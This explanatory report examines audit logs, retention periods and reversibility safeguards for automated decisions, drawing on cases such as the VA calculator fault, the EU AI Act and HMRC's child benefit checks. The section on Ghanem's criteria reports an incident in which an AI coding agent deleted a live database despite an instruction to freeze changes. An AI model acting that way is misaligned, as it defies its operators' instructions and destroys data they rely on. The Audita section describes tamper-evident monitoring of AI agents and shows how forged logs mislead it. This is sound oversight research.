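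The benefits administration could still look for underpaid veterans without the old rules. The law on these payments last changed in 2011, before the newer calculator existed, so the administration could run veterans' recorded disabilities through the older calculator and compare the results with what it pays. It would have to include the veterans it had told were entitled to nothing. A correct rule and the original facts are enough to find the people harmed by an error, but finding its cause and start date also requires the faulty rule.

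VA OIG recommended that the administration correct the errors and plan further tests, but neither recommendation required it to search for people it had underpaid. The administration accepted both, with a target date of 31 July 2025. It had disabled the newer calculator in October 2024, about eight months after VA OIG formally notified it of the review.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

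Article 12 lists what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Because there is no such list for benefits or credit systems, a provider could argue that its logs comply even if they omit the address on a notice or the recipients of a decision.

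Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions with their own record-keeping duties keep the logs as part of those records. According to a guide by aai-institute, Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use AI systems.

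None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

| System | Logging duties start |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, as in hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
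| Already in use before its start date, for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Already in use before its start date, for anyone else | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row matters most for lenders and employers. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet these logging rules. The same exemption applies to another copy of the model, even if it goes into use later.

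The list of amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. But a new provision lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for regulated products whose safety laws already provide equal protection.

Many of the systems in the earlier sections might fall outside the AI Act. It applies to software that "infers" how to produce its output, a definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees followed steps written by people, which probably does not count as inference. The boundary is uncertain, because the 2026 regulation's list of AI types includes expert systems, which also apply rules that people supply. Governments should therefore not rely on the Act to preserve the evidence needed to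 correct another failure like Robodebt.

### Six months of logs and a two-year fault

The six-month minimum is short compared with the faults in this account. If a system makes decisions at a steady rate, a fault runs for T months and the organisation keeps its logs for R months, the share of faulty decisions it can no longer reconstruct when it discovers the fault is:

**1 − R/T, if T is longer than R**

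If a fault ran for 24 months and logs were kept for six, the benefits system would have made 73,000 wrong decisions, and the logs for about 54,750 of them (75%) would be gone.

| How long the fault ran | Logs kept 6 months | Logs kept 12 months | Logs kept 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% lost | 0% lost | 0% lost |
| 24 months | 75% lost | 50% lost | 0% lost |
| 52 months, as with Robodebt | 88% lost | 77% lost | 54% lost |

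When logs are deleted after a fixed period, the missing ones are the oldest, so they cover the people who have been harmed the longest. If a fault harms new people at a steady rate, and each loses the same amount every day until it stops, people without logs bear 1 − (R/T)² of the total loss, where R is how long logs are kept and T is how long the fault lasts. With six-month logs and a 24-month fault, that is about 94%.

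Automatic deletion continues after the fault is discovered unless someone suspends it. If nobody does so for three months after the fault ends, only records of the last three months of faulty decisions survive, and the share lost rises from 75% to 87.5%. The 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data, but such an order cannot recover logs that have already been deleted.

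These figures are based on the log being the only record. Benefits agencies and banks usually keep case files for years, and a file with the right inputs may be enough to recalculate a payment without the log. Six months may also be enough where faults are found quickly, as in the earlier example where detection took 118 days. The Act requires an "appropriate" period, so regulators could ask for more. A sensible period would cover the longest plausible delay in detecting a fault, the time for an appeal and the time needed to suspend deletion.

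### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Keeping logs longer means holding more personal data. After two years, the benefits system would have logs of 3.65 million decisions, many containing details of health, income and family. A thief could steal the logs, and an agency could be tempted to use them for another purpose, such as searching old claims for fraud.

An agency can reduce the risk by splitting the record. It can keep the case number, rule version, result and date for many years, since these are enough to identify the decisions made under a faulty version. It can store medical reports under tighter access rules and delete them earlier. Some systems keep only a *hash* of a document, a short code computed from its contents. An investigator can use the hash to prove that a surviving copy is unchanged, but not to rebuild a lost document.

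Deleting sensitive data too early can also hinder redress. Under the 2026 regulation, an organisation may in exceptional cases use data on characteristics such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in a system, but must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It is unclear whether correcting the bias includes correcting past decisions. If an organisation deletes the data as soon as it fixes its model, it may be unable to find the people the old model harmed, so it should list them first.

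### An unfinished standard

Companies will look to technical standards to learn what a compliant log contains. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had just reached its final draft. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage of consultation. The companion is meant to connect the technical work to the AI Act, so that companies that follow it can presume they comply. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives the international standard a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft.

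VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft. The draft called for logs of routine operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention, with times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identities. For errors, it listed codes, messages, severity and the steps the system took to recover. It covered who may read, write or delete logs but did not require a fixed format.

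Much of that list suits software that breaks down, but the harmful decisions in earlier sections mostly came from software that ran smoothly. An error log could have captured a failure message from the VA's calculator, but not its wrong finding that a blind veteran was entitled to nothing, because that finding involved no technical error. A company could therefore keep a complete record of technical errors and still be unable to reconstruct the decisions that hurt people.

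### Logs that nobody reads

An audit trail mainly improves repair, the q in the accounting formula for H, and shortens the detection lag only if somebody uses it. VA staff filed the calculator's results in veterans' folders, but it was an allegation that revealed the fault. Knight Capital's staff likewise did not read the warning emails.

The VA also had an unusually easy way to check for errors, because it owned two calculators that should have agreed. It could have run a few hundred combinations of disabilities through both after every update and investigated each difference. This test requires no personal data and no waiting for outcomes. It would miss any error that both calculators shared, but it would have exposed the ones in the inspector general's report.

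### Language models that do not repeat themselves

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may give different answers to the same inputs, even when its operator has turned off the random choice of words. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidates for the next word have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks and so change the rest of the answer.

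Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, had to fix the model's weights and random seeds to repeat a run exactly. They also had to process requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several together changes the order of the arithmetic. An agency that rents a model from a supplier usually controls none of this, and the supplier may withdraw the model. The agency should therefore store the original output rather than rely on regenerating it.

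Repeated runs can still show how much a decision depended on chance. If a model refuses the same application in 60 of 100 reruns and approves it in 40, chance played a large part in the original refusal. A person should then decide the case, because the outcome of another run would also depend largely on chance.

A model's written explanation is not enough to reconstruct a decision, because the model generates it as more text and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the decision. An auditor can test the explanation by changing the fact it mentions. If a model attributes a refusal to a short employment history, the auditor can lengthen the history and rerun the application several times with nothing else changed. If the refusals stop, employment history probably mattered. If they continue, the explanation may be false, or the applicant may have had another problem that was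 enough on its own for refusal.

### Tracing harm through several AI agents

Finding the cause of a result is harder when several AI agents, programs that act with some independence, share the work. One might read a claimant's documents, another estimate their income and a third issue the decision. Du and Chen built a system called Audita to work out which agents contributed to a harmful outcome.

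Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key and lists the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, the system computes one code from all the messages in that period and links it to the previous code. Changing a message later would change the code, so an auditor can detect tampering.

After something goes wrong, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns events with the remaining messages changed, to see which changes would have prevented the harm. An agent's degree of responsibility is:

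**ρ = 1 ÷ (number of messages changed + number of other facts held fixed)**

Audita scores each agent using the smallest combination of messages that includes one from that agent and would have to change to prevent the harm. If one wrong message caused the harm alone, its sender gets 1. If two agents each sent a command that was enough to stop a payment, both commands would have to change for the payment to go through, so each agent gets ½. A method that identifies only one culprit would choose between them arbitrarily. Audita then checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

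In the first experiments, teams of language models solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers planted some faults. Each method's score was the total difference between the responsibility it assigned and the correct amounts, so zero is perfect. Audita scored 0.159 without access to the right answers to the problems. A language model that read the log and named a culprit scored 0.589, and the best rival method scored 0.223. But that rival was more accurate than Audita with the smallest model tested.

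In simulated robot accidents modelled on public accident records, Audita assigned responsibility perfectly. In 300 accidents that had no culprit, it blamed nobody, while the language models always named someone, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". Audita's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers defined correct responsibility with the same theory of causation that Audita applies.

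The researchers also moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record. In these simulations, the incomplete record caused Audita to miss 0.157 of the responsibility on its scale, but it did not assign too much to anyone in 1,200 trials. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis blamed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The forgeries had no effect when the log was signed.

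Audita lost its advantage on 184 logs from another benchmark, which it could read but not rerun. It identified the responsible agent in 41% of them, compared with 41% to 51% for the language models. Being able to rerun events therefore helped more than reading the log cleverly, which is also a reason for agencies to keep old rule versions and original inputs.

All this evidence comes from simulations and mathematics problems, not from decisions about real people. The method also requires harm to occur at a definite moment, so it does not cover losses that build up gradually, like rent arrears. It never finds fault with an agent that complied with its registered duties. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, so a similar audit could clear it even though the fault lay in the rule. The audit could find the officials at fault only if the operator had also registered their duty to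 check that the rule was lawful.

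## Making individual decisions reversible

With good records, an agency can work out which decisions to undo, but by then a benefit cut that took effect overnight may have done months of damage. If the system delays each cut, an error caught before the cut takes effect does no damage. An agency can build in this delay from the start, without knowing which decisions will turn out to be wrong.

### Records, effects and people

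Undoing a decision can mean correcting a record, reversing an effect or restoring a person to their earlier position. Suppose a licensing agency's software wrongly suspends a courier's driving licence. An official can correct the record in seconds. Reversing the effect takes longer, because her insurer has cancelled her policy and she needs a new one before she can drive. Restoring her earlier position would also mean getting back the job she lost, and the agency has no power over her employer.

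The better measure of a decision's reversibility is what the person would still lack a month after the correction. An agency that calls a decision reversible may mean only that it can correct the record.

Wrong approvals can be hard to reverse too. An agency can correct a wrongly refused payment by paying arrears, but it can undo a wrongly granted one only by demanding money that the person may already have spent. Quick approvals are therefore safest for claimants when the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes.

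### Five ways to leave time for correction

In the simplest design, the agency gives the person notice of what it intends to do and why, then waits for an answer before acting. This prevents errors that the person can easily disprove, such as when a matching program counts someone else's wages as theirs. HMRC, the UK tax authority, now gives a month's notice in some cases before it stops child benefit. Giving notice takes staff time, and the agency keeps paying people who turn out to be ineligible. Notice fails if the letter goes to an old address, does not explain the problem or leaves too little time to reply. Michigan's unemployment agency sent questionnaires before it made fraud findings, but its software treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud.

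A provisional decision that lapses unless someone confirms it puts the burden on the agency instead. For example, software might suspend a payment for 14 days, after which the payment resumes unless an official has reviewed the file. A suspension then cannot continue merely because nobody looked at it. But the person still goes without the payment for 14 days, and the agency needs enough reviewers. The benefits system from the first section makes 500 adverse decisions a day, and ten careful reviewers can check 280. The other 220 would lapse, including about 176 that were right. Managers might respond by having staff confirm suspensions in batches or by letting the software issue a new suspension whenever an old one expires, either of which would defeat the purpose.

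Continued payment during an appeal protects people from losing income while they wait. It also makes slow appeals expensive for the agency, which gives managers a reason to speed them up. But some people with weak cases will appeal to keep the money coming. If claimants who lose have to repay it, people with good cases may be too afraid of debt to accept the payments. Continued payment does nothing for people who do not appeal, and little for new applicants, who have no existing payment to continue.

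#### Holding periods

A holding period delays every adverse decision by a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone objects. This gives the agency time to notice a shared fault. In the first section's example, a fault harms 100 people a day for 70 days, or 7,000 in total. With a 30-day hold, the agency can cancel the last 30 days of decisions when it stops the system, because they have not yet taken effect. This reduces the number of people harmed to 4,000.

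That saving depends on how the agency learns of the fault. If it does not warn people in advance and finds out only when they complain about missing money, the hold also delays the complaints by 30 days. The agency then stops the system on day 100 instead of day 70, and 7,000 people are still harmed. A holding period therefore works best when the agency notifies people before it stops their payments, because their replies can reveal the fault during the hold. If enough replies arrive for the agency to find and stop the fault within 30 days, nobody loses a payment.

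The agency pays ineligible people for longer, as it does when it gives notice. It should not hold approvals, because of the harm that waiting causes, as explained earlier.

#### Human confirmation before a permanent step

Some actions, such as an eviction or the sale of a home, are so hard to undo that a person should confirm them first. Few cases reach that point, so reviewing them carefully takes less work than reviewing every initial decision. If 1% of the 500 adverse decisions a day led to an eviction, the agency would review five cases a day. Wells Fargo could have recalculated each borrower's eligibility just before completing a foreclosure, though this would have helped only if the reviewer had also checked the inflated legal fees.

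The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes real-time oversight as the critical window in which someone can still intervene before an output takes effect (EDPS, 2025). Its guidance also lists wrong assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system. If they lack either, their confirmation of an output is only a formality.

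Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. An EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk is high. For an eviction, fail-safe should mean that the eviction does not go ahead if the reviewer is ill or the queue is full.

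UK data protection law gives people a right to human intervention, but only after a fully automated decision, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. They can also get an explanation, make representations and contest the outcome. None of these rights by itself delays the decision's effect.

### Hearings before payments stop

American courts have long debated whether correcting a decision later is enough. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged a procedure that stopped their welfare payments first and offered a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled that constitutional due process required a hearing before the cut-off, because an eligible person could otherwise lose the means to live while waiting. Recipients were entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question witnesses against them, and an impartial decision-maker.

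Justice Hugo Black dissented, warning that if governments could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate new applicants more thoroughly before paying them anything. Protecting people already on benefits could then make new applicants wait longer.

The Court limited the principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits. It weighed three factors: the person's interest in the payment, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. It decided that a hearing after the cut-off was enough because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, medical reports could settle most cases on paper, and people who won would receive back pay.

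Back pay replaces a person's lost income, but it may not restore their earlier position. The wait for a final decision could last more than a year. According to the dissent, George Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after his payments stopped.

The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about the error rate. The Court noted that the reversal rate was 58.6% among decisions that people had continued to contest after an internal review, but 3.3% overall. Neither figure measures how many of the people who never appealed had wrongly lost their benefits.

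In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation weakens these protections. Programmers can change a policy while translating it into code, and people cannot prepare for a hearing if the notice does not explain the decision. She also thought the balancing test in *Mathews* suited software badly. If an expert would charge £20,000 to examine a program and one claimant has £1,200 at stake, the examination looks wasteful. But if the program has made the same mistake with 7,000 people, £8.4 million is at stake. Citron proposed audit trails, better software testing, training for hearing officers on automation bias, and a requirement that officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision.

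### The value of waiting for information

Economists have studied a similar choice, such as whether a government should flood a valley for a dam while biologists are still surveying it. If the government waits for the survey's results, it can still build the dam, but if it builds first, the results come too late to affect the decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that losing the chance to use later information counts against acting now, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Claude Henry showed the same year that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible actions too often. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called *option value*.

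A benefits office faces this problem when it suspects that a claimant is ineligible. Suppose the claimant has a 40% chance of being ineligible, a month's payment is £100, and a wrongful suspension does £300 of harm. If the office gives a month's notice, it will learn whether the claimant is eligible. If it suspends the payment at once, it has a 60% chance of harming an eligible person, so the expected loss is 0.6 × £300 = £180. If it waits, it has a 40% chance of paying an ineligible person for another month, so the expected loss is 0.4 × £100 = £40.

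More generally, let p be the probability that the claimant is ineligible, h the harm from a wrongful suspension and m the payment during the notice period:

**Expected loss from suspending at once = (1 − p)h**

**Expected loss from waiting = pm**

Immediate suspension is better only when p is greater than h/(h + m), which is 75% here. If a wrongful suspension would probably lead to eviction and do £3,000 of harm, the office would need to be about 97% sure.

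Suppose the office could not look at the case again and six monthly payments remained. Paying all six would have an expected loss of 0.4 × £600 = £240, so suspending at a loss of £180 would be better. Being able to wait a month and then decide reduces the loss from £180 to £40, so the option value is £140. An official who overlooks that option would suspend the payment.

#### When notice works badly

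The advantage of waiting shrinks if notice helps dishonest claimants or honest people cannot reply in time:

| What happens during the month | Loss from suspending at once | Loss from waiting | Suspending at once is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice reveals the truth | £180 | £40 | 75% |
| One in ten ineligible claimants hides £500 | £180 | £60 | 67% |
| Every ineligible claimant hides £500 | £180 | £240 | 33% |
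| Half of eligible claimants cannot reply in time | £180 | £130 | 60% |
| No eligible claimant can reply in time | £180 | £220 | 0% |

The rows about hidden money assume that the office could have recovered the £500 if it had acted without warning. Waiting is still better if only a few people would hide money, so an office needs evidence about how many would before it skips notice. It could also protect the money more narrowly, for instance by freezing a disputed lump sum while continuing the monthly payment.

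The last two rows assume that the office stops paying everyone who has not replied by the end of the month. Waiting then has the lower expected loss only if at least 22% of eligible people reply. The office can reduce the expected loss by contacting people who do not reply. Suppose half of eligible people reply and no ineligible people do, which leaves 70% of claimants silent. Phoning them at £10 a call costs an average of £7 per claimant. If the calls reach half of the eligible people who had not replied, they prevent an average of £45 of harm.

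#### How sure an agency can be

The benefits system from the first section gets 80% of its adverse decisions right. If those decisions were all suspensions and each wrongful one did £300 of harm, suspending immediately would be slightly better than waiting, with an expected loss of £60 per decision instead of £80. At the £1,000 loss used in the first section, the agency would need to be 91% sure that a suspension was right before imposing it immediately, so it should wait.

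But a shared fault can make such a percentage badly wrong without anyone noticing. Michigan eventually reversed 85% of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone. Past accuracy is therefore a weak reason to skip notice, particularly just after an agency changes its rules or data.

### How Canada grades reversibility

Canada's federal departments must consider reversibility before they start using an automated system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated on 28 May 2026, is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Its section on impact covers reversibility and duration, along with matters such as rights, health and income. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, and the percentage scored places the system in one of four levels.

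The level determines what the department must do. The Government of Canada amended the underlying directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table combines the tool's current score ranges with the descriptions and requirements in the government's 2024 draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level and score | Likely impact in the draft | Who may decide | Outside experts | Who approves the system |
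|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible and brief | Software alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing | A person makes the final decision | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
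| IV: 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | At least two | Treasury Board |

At every level, the draft requires a public explanation of how the system works. From Level II up, anyone refused a benefit or service must also receive an explanation of their own case. At Levels I and II, staff take part in quality checks and can override the software. An earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, already required a human to make the final decision at the top two levels.

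Reversibility has less influence on the score than these descriptions suggest. The impact section is worth at most 52 points. A system with the maximum there and nothing elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, so software could make the decisions alone. Real systems would also get points for their data and design, but an irreversible effect does not automatically put a system in Level IV. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration, while the current page lists these among several factors.

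Two scoring rules can lower the level further. First, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so an official who has never considered whether a decision can be undone may record less risk than one who has. Second, if a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, its risk score is reduced by 15%. A system with 90 risk points would score 53% and need a human decision-maker, but the deduction would lower its score to 45%, and it would no longer need one.

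The draft treats reversibility as something to measure but does little to increase it. No level requires advance warning of an individual refusal, a holding period, or continued payment during an appeal. The required notice tells people that a department uses automation, not that their own payment is about to stop. The draft does say that ways to challenge a decision must be timely, effective and easy to access. It also requires departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to correct problems.

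### Reversibility as a condition for automation

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) proposes five criteria for how far AI may act alone, but only in software security, where AI systems write, defend and test computer programs. Ghanem considers the most important criterion to be whether someone can undo an action, because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". The other four are how much harm the action could do, whether there is time for a person to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs.

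An AI system may work unsupervised only if its actions can be undone quickly and automatically, could do little harm, are checked independently and give attackers little influence. When there is no time for review, the system may act within limits a person has set in advance, provided the action is reversible or can be independently checked. For example, it could block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically, like a suspension that lapses unless someone confirms it.

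Under this scheme, an organisation may automate more actions if it makes them easier to undo. For example, an AI system may disconnect a server on its own if the organisation has built and tested an automatic way to restore it. Otherwise, a person has to approve the disconnection. Canada's questionnaire gives organisations a weaker incentive to do this, because reversibility is only one part of a large total score.

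Ghanem cites a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The data survived because the platform had a stored copy. He concludes that the ability to recover mattered more than the instruction.

Ghanem supports the proposal with arguments, but not with an experiment showing that organisations following it would do less harm. He also warns that physical systems would need separate treatment because many of their effects cannot be undone. The same caution applies to benefits and loans. A restored server works as it did before, but a tenant whose payments resume may already have an eviction notice. An agency that used his test would have to apply it to the person's situation as well as the database.

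### When reversibility excuses careless decisions

An agency that expects to correct mistakes later may try less hard to avoid them. Suppose the benefits system's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% because managers cut testing, and appeals then correct half of the errors. That leaves 100 wrong decisions a day, the same as at 2% with no appeals. But another 100 people a day have had to appeal to get money they were owed, and managers who look only at final outcomes won't see this.

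Ghanem's phrase about turning an error into a cost leaves open who bears that cost. A company that restores its own server bears it itself, but by the time an agency corrects a benefit after an appeal, the claimant has already lost time, worried and perhaps been charged late fees. An agency can limit this problem by counting every reversed decision as an error and compensating people for the delay, so that careless first decisions show up in its error figures and its budget.

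#### Who manages to appeal

Appeals also help some people more than others. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and used an algorithm to estimate grades for 175,000 students. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that if students could appeal individually, wealthier families would probably do so more often, whether or not their children's grades were wrong. Appeals would also not correct any grades that the algorithm had set too high for students at wealthy schools.

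This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on data about who appeals. Robodebt shows how few people may reach a tribunal, but not how income or education affected who gave up.

Unequal appeal rates could leave the remaining errors unevenly distributed. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 500 people who are good at dealing with officials and 500 who are not. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 300 wrong refusals remain in the first group and 450 in the second. The total falls from 1,000 to 750, but the second group's share rises from half to 60%.

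Appeals can increase the total number of errors if reviewers approve people who should have been refused. In this example, more than 250 wrongful approvals would outweigh the 250 corrections. Psyche cites research dating back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 that found adding human judgement to a simple statistical tool tends to increase mistakes. That evidence applies best to tools that work reasonably well, so it is a poor reason to deny a review to someone accused by a system like Michigan's.

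The essay proposes replacing individual challenges with a right to a well-calibrated system, which auditors or an ombudsman would enforce. Audits can help people who never complain, but they take time, and a tenant who has lost her benefit needs an answer before the rent is due. An agency can offer both audits and individual challenges, and it can also choose designs that work without an appeal. Continuing payments during an appeal would not help the 450 people who did not challenge their refusals. But if they were existing claimants, a suspension that lapsed unless an official confirmed it could protect them.

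## Staged rollouts, caps and stop controls

Even when an agency can undo a decision, the person affected loses time and worries, so it matters how many people a new system reaches before anyone knows whether it works. An agency can use a *staged rollout*, starting small and expanding only as good results come in. It can also prepare a *stop control*, a mechanism that halts the system's decisions or their effects.

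### How each control works

The safest first test is a silent trial, in which the software processes real cases but staff still decide them in the usual way, so the software's output affects nobody. The agency then compares the two sets of results. This can expose bad data and bad rules, but it can't show how people will react to a letter, because nobody receives one.

A pilot applies the system to a small number of real people, ideally chosen at random so that they resemble those who come later. The agency then expands in steps, perhaps from 50 cases a week to 200, 1,000 and 5,000. Before each step, it writes down the results that would justify the next one, because managers who have promised savings will be tempted to accept whatever results they get. It also has to wait for those results, so if a case takes six weeks to resolve, the three waits between those four levels add 18 weeks.

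A cap limits the number of new cases even when staff could handle more. An automatic halt stops the system when a measure crosses a limit, without waiting for a meeting. Some useful measures need no outcome data. Suppose the benefits system from the first section normally refuses 400 of its 5,000 claimants a day, and a faulty update adds 100 wrong refusals. If claims are independent, the daily number of refusals has a standard deviation of about 19, so it would rarely exceed a limit of 460 by chance. The fault would push it past that limit on the first day, instead of going unrecognised for 60 days. Real claims vary more than this, so the limit would need to be higher. Like the cumulative-sum monitor, the halt would also miss a fault present at launch.

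One named official, or a deputy on nights and holidays, should have the authority to stop the system before anyone has found the cause of a problem. The agency also needs staff, instructions and records for handling cases by hand, and a rule for what happens to people while the system is stopped. For people already receiving a benefit, the safest rule is usually to keep paying it.

### HMRC's child benefit checks

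HMRC, the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) how HMRC used airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find families who had moved abroad.

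The scheme used data matching, not artificial intelligence, and HMRC says its staff, rather than software, suspended the payments. The Home Office had warned that travel data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a person who cancels a trip can appear to have left the country. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

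#### The 2024 pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024. The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants and flagged 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 from the list for reasons such as a death or a government posting abroad. It removed another 527 because Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records showed they had jobs in the UK. It suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

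HMRC found 61% of those 3,656 ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and a cross-government board recommended a wider rollout. HMRC also took the 61% as support for suspending payments before hearing from families. But it had also stopped payments to the other 1,411 claimants, who were eligible.

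#### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC then moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after the suspension. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Dunton (2025), in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, reports that HMRC's head told MPs the department had "streamlined" the programme.

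For people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, HMRC also lengthened the letter from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions, and did not test the new form. In a third, accidental change, the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risks. The board that approved the data sharing did not hear of the changes, and its rules did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot.

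A successful pilot is evidence only for the process that the agency piloted. HMRC could have used the pilot's records to predict one effect of removing the payroll check. Without it, HMRC would have suspended 527 more people in the pilot, one for every seven it did suspend, despite evidence that they worked in the UK.

A pilot also helps only if someone examines the results closely enough. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so the travel data show them leaving but not returning. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reports an HMRC director's explanation that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 Northern Ireland cases, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants (90%) turned out to be eligible. If the pilot's rate was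 close to that, 140 cases were enough to reveal the problem, provided HMRC looked at them separately. The payroll check might have hidden part of the pattern by removing some of those cases first.

#### From 268 cases a week to 5,240

HMRC's rollout began slowly in August 2025, with about 2,000 enquiries in seven weeks. These could have served as a first step, but HMRC did not wait for the results. When it began to speed up, in the week of 8 September, 1,755 were still active, so it had finished only about one in eight.

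| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls handled, as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |
| 3 November | 0 | 19% |

In *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament that HMRC learned in mid-October that removing the payroll check had caused the wrong people to be included. Yet the week of 20 October was the busiest of the rollout, and from that week until it stopped, HMRC suspended about 5,600 more claimants. If the share who were eligible matched the rollout's overall rate, even a two-week delay in stopping at that volume affected about 3,300 eligible claimants.

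In another answer, Tomlinson said that HMRC had arrangements for sharing weekly management information and staff feedback. It had no rule for acting on them. If HMRC had agreed to halt whenever calls exceeded 12% of active enquiries, it would have stopped after the week of 29 September, with about 9,600 enquiries opened instead of 24,000. But that limit is easy to pick with hindsight, and HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases.

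The share of eligible people among finished cases would have been a misleading trigger for a halt, because eligible families tend to answer quickly, while the cases of people who never reply close last. Monthly figures in a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), show that only 8% of the cases closed by December had ended in a finding of ineligibility, but by February the share was 41%. A limit based on early results could therefore halt even a well-run exercise. A fairer limit would compare cases with pilot cases of the same age.

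#### The halt and the 59%

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, it had brought back a simpler payroll check, let people confirm their eligibility by phone and given them four more weeks to reply. It also apologised and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. Using the payroll check, it had automatically resumed 5,327 payments by mid-November.

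The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Unresolved | 0 | 628 (3%) |

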